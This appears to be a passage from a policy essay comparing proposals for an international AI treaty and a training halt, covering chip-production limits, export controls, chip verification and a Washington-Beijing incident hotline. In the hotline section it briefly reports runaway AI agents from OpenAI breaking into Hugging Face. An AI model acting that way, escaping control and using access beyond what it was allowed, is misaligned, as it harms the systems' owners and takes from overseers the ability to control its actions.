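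Rejecting the treaty wouldn't remove this danger, because a government that fears a rival's AI project may attack it with or without a treaty. Barnett and colleagues describe another plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which states deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Under a treaty, inspectors could at least show that some governments' fears are mistaken. The draft would be safer if it limited members to sanctions and sabotage until inspectors had confirmed a violation.

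### What happens when the halt ends

A halt on training doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow a hundredfold by 2030. If that happened during a halt, a training run that would have taken 100 days on all the world's chips at the start might take one day at the end. Developers could then jump straight to a far more capable model, without first building a series of slightly better ones and learning from each one's failures.

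Scher and colleagues would let the council limit chip production to prevent such a stockpile. Barnett and colleagues also consider stopping production of new AI chips. That would be easier to check than most other measures, because only a few dozen highly advanced factories make the chips and rival states could see whether those factories had shut down. Destroying existing chips as well would add more protection. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, but they decided against the idea because people would lose the use of today's AI.

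If the halt ended as planned, the council could raise the cap in small steps, testing the models at each. The danger is greater if the treaty collapses, because every country would then have both the chips and a reason to hurry. People who doubt that the treaty will last therefore have the most reason to want a limit on chip production.

### Buying time with export controls

Amodei would rather slow down while keeping China behind, so he pairs his waiting period with tighter controls on chip exports. A six-month delay would use up a six-month American lead, but only half of a 12-month one.

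This works only if the companies spend the extra time on safety. Without a law that makes them slow down, they could use a longer lead to earn more money or get further ahead. The controls may also encourage China to make its own chips, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to trace than chips from TSMC. And if the estimates of smuggling are right, many chips have reached China despite the controls.

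Better checks could help with that last problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video tours of data centres in which the auditor directs the camera, and short-notice requests for buyers to send back particular chips. A buyer who had secretly resold a chip couldn't return it. A government would still have to cut off buyers who failed these checks. The checks would also give officials practice for a wider treaty.

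Export controls have a different purpose in the MIRI draft. Only countries that joined could buy AI chips, and they would have to use them under supervision. That gives China a reason to join, whereas Amodei's version offers it nothing in return for caution. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise. If the United States could verify how buyers used their chips, it could replace bans on whole countries with bans on particular uses.

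### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and what it called a Super Intelligence Dialogue. In its statement a day later, China called the dialogue an AI dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation.

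Such a hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it wouldn't limit what anyone trains. If runaway agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power station, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack.

Scher and colleagues expect a treaty between the two governments to take shape in stages. In the first, both countries would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids. In the second, they would set up secure communication and notify each other of their largest training runs. They would not negotiate a cap or test ways to check it until the third.

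Wider diplomacy has moved away from such a treaty. Its technical body would be the kind of new regulator that the G20 principles advise against, and Trump is unlikely to ban a technology he has promised to encourage.

A trial of inspections would require much less of both governments. Each could open one commercial data centre to the other's inspectors for a month, with no limit on training and no penalty for what the inspectors found. The trial would show which checks worked and how many secrets those checks exposed, and both governments would already have that evidence if a serious accident made them want a quick halt.
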